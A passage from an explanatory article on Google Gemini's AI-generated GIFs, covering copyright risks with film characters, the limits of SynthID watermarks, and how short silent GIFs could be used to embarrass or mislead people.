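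With **a film character**, the main issue is copyright. Someone who wants an animated hero to shrug could upload a still from the film or type the character's name. Uploading the still breaks Google's rules if the user has no right to use it. Even if the user only types the name, the GIF may still infringe the copyright in the character. Whether it does can depend on the country, because some laws allow more parody than others. GIF libraries are full of film scenes, and people rarely get into trouble for sending one to a friend. A shop that put the character in an advertisement would take a much bigger risk. SynthID and Content Credentials identify where a GIF came from, but they don't show whether its maker had permission.

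### How much harm a silent loop can do

The early articles, including those by McNeal and Ny Ando A., report no misuse of Gemini's GIFs. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the articles appeared within days of the launch and people who see a misleading GIF often don't know which app made it.

GIFs are likely to do less harm than ordinary AI videos. Three seconds is too short for most false stories, and a silent clip can't contain a fake confession in a cloned voice. Many people also expect GIFs to be exaggerated. Someone determined to deceive voters has better tools, including Omni's own 15-second videos with speech.

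But GIFs spread with little context. They play automatically, usually have no date or source, and people copy them from chat to chat. Many familiar GIFs come from real footage, so some viewers may assume that a new one does too. Google advises people to look for garbled text and for mistakes in hands or teeth, but a small picture with 256 colours can hide these details. A faked stumble, sneer or refused handshake needs no sound and fits into three seconds, and whoever posts the GIF can supply the story in a caption.

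The low-risk argument is convincing for elaborate lies, but much less so for small, embarrassing incidents that viewers have little reason to question. Watermarks can help when such a GIF becomes public, because one journalist who checks an early copy can inform everyone else. They do little for an employee whose colleagues pass around a humiliating GIF, which can make the employee dread coming to work even if everyone in the office knows it is fake. There, it matters more whether Gemini blocks the request to make the GIF and whether the messaging service removes it quickly.
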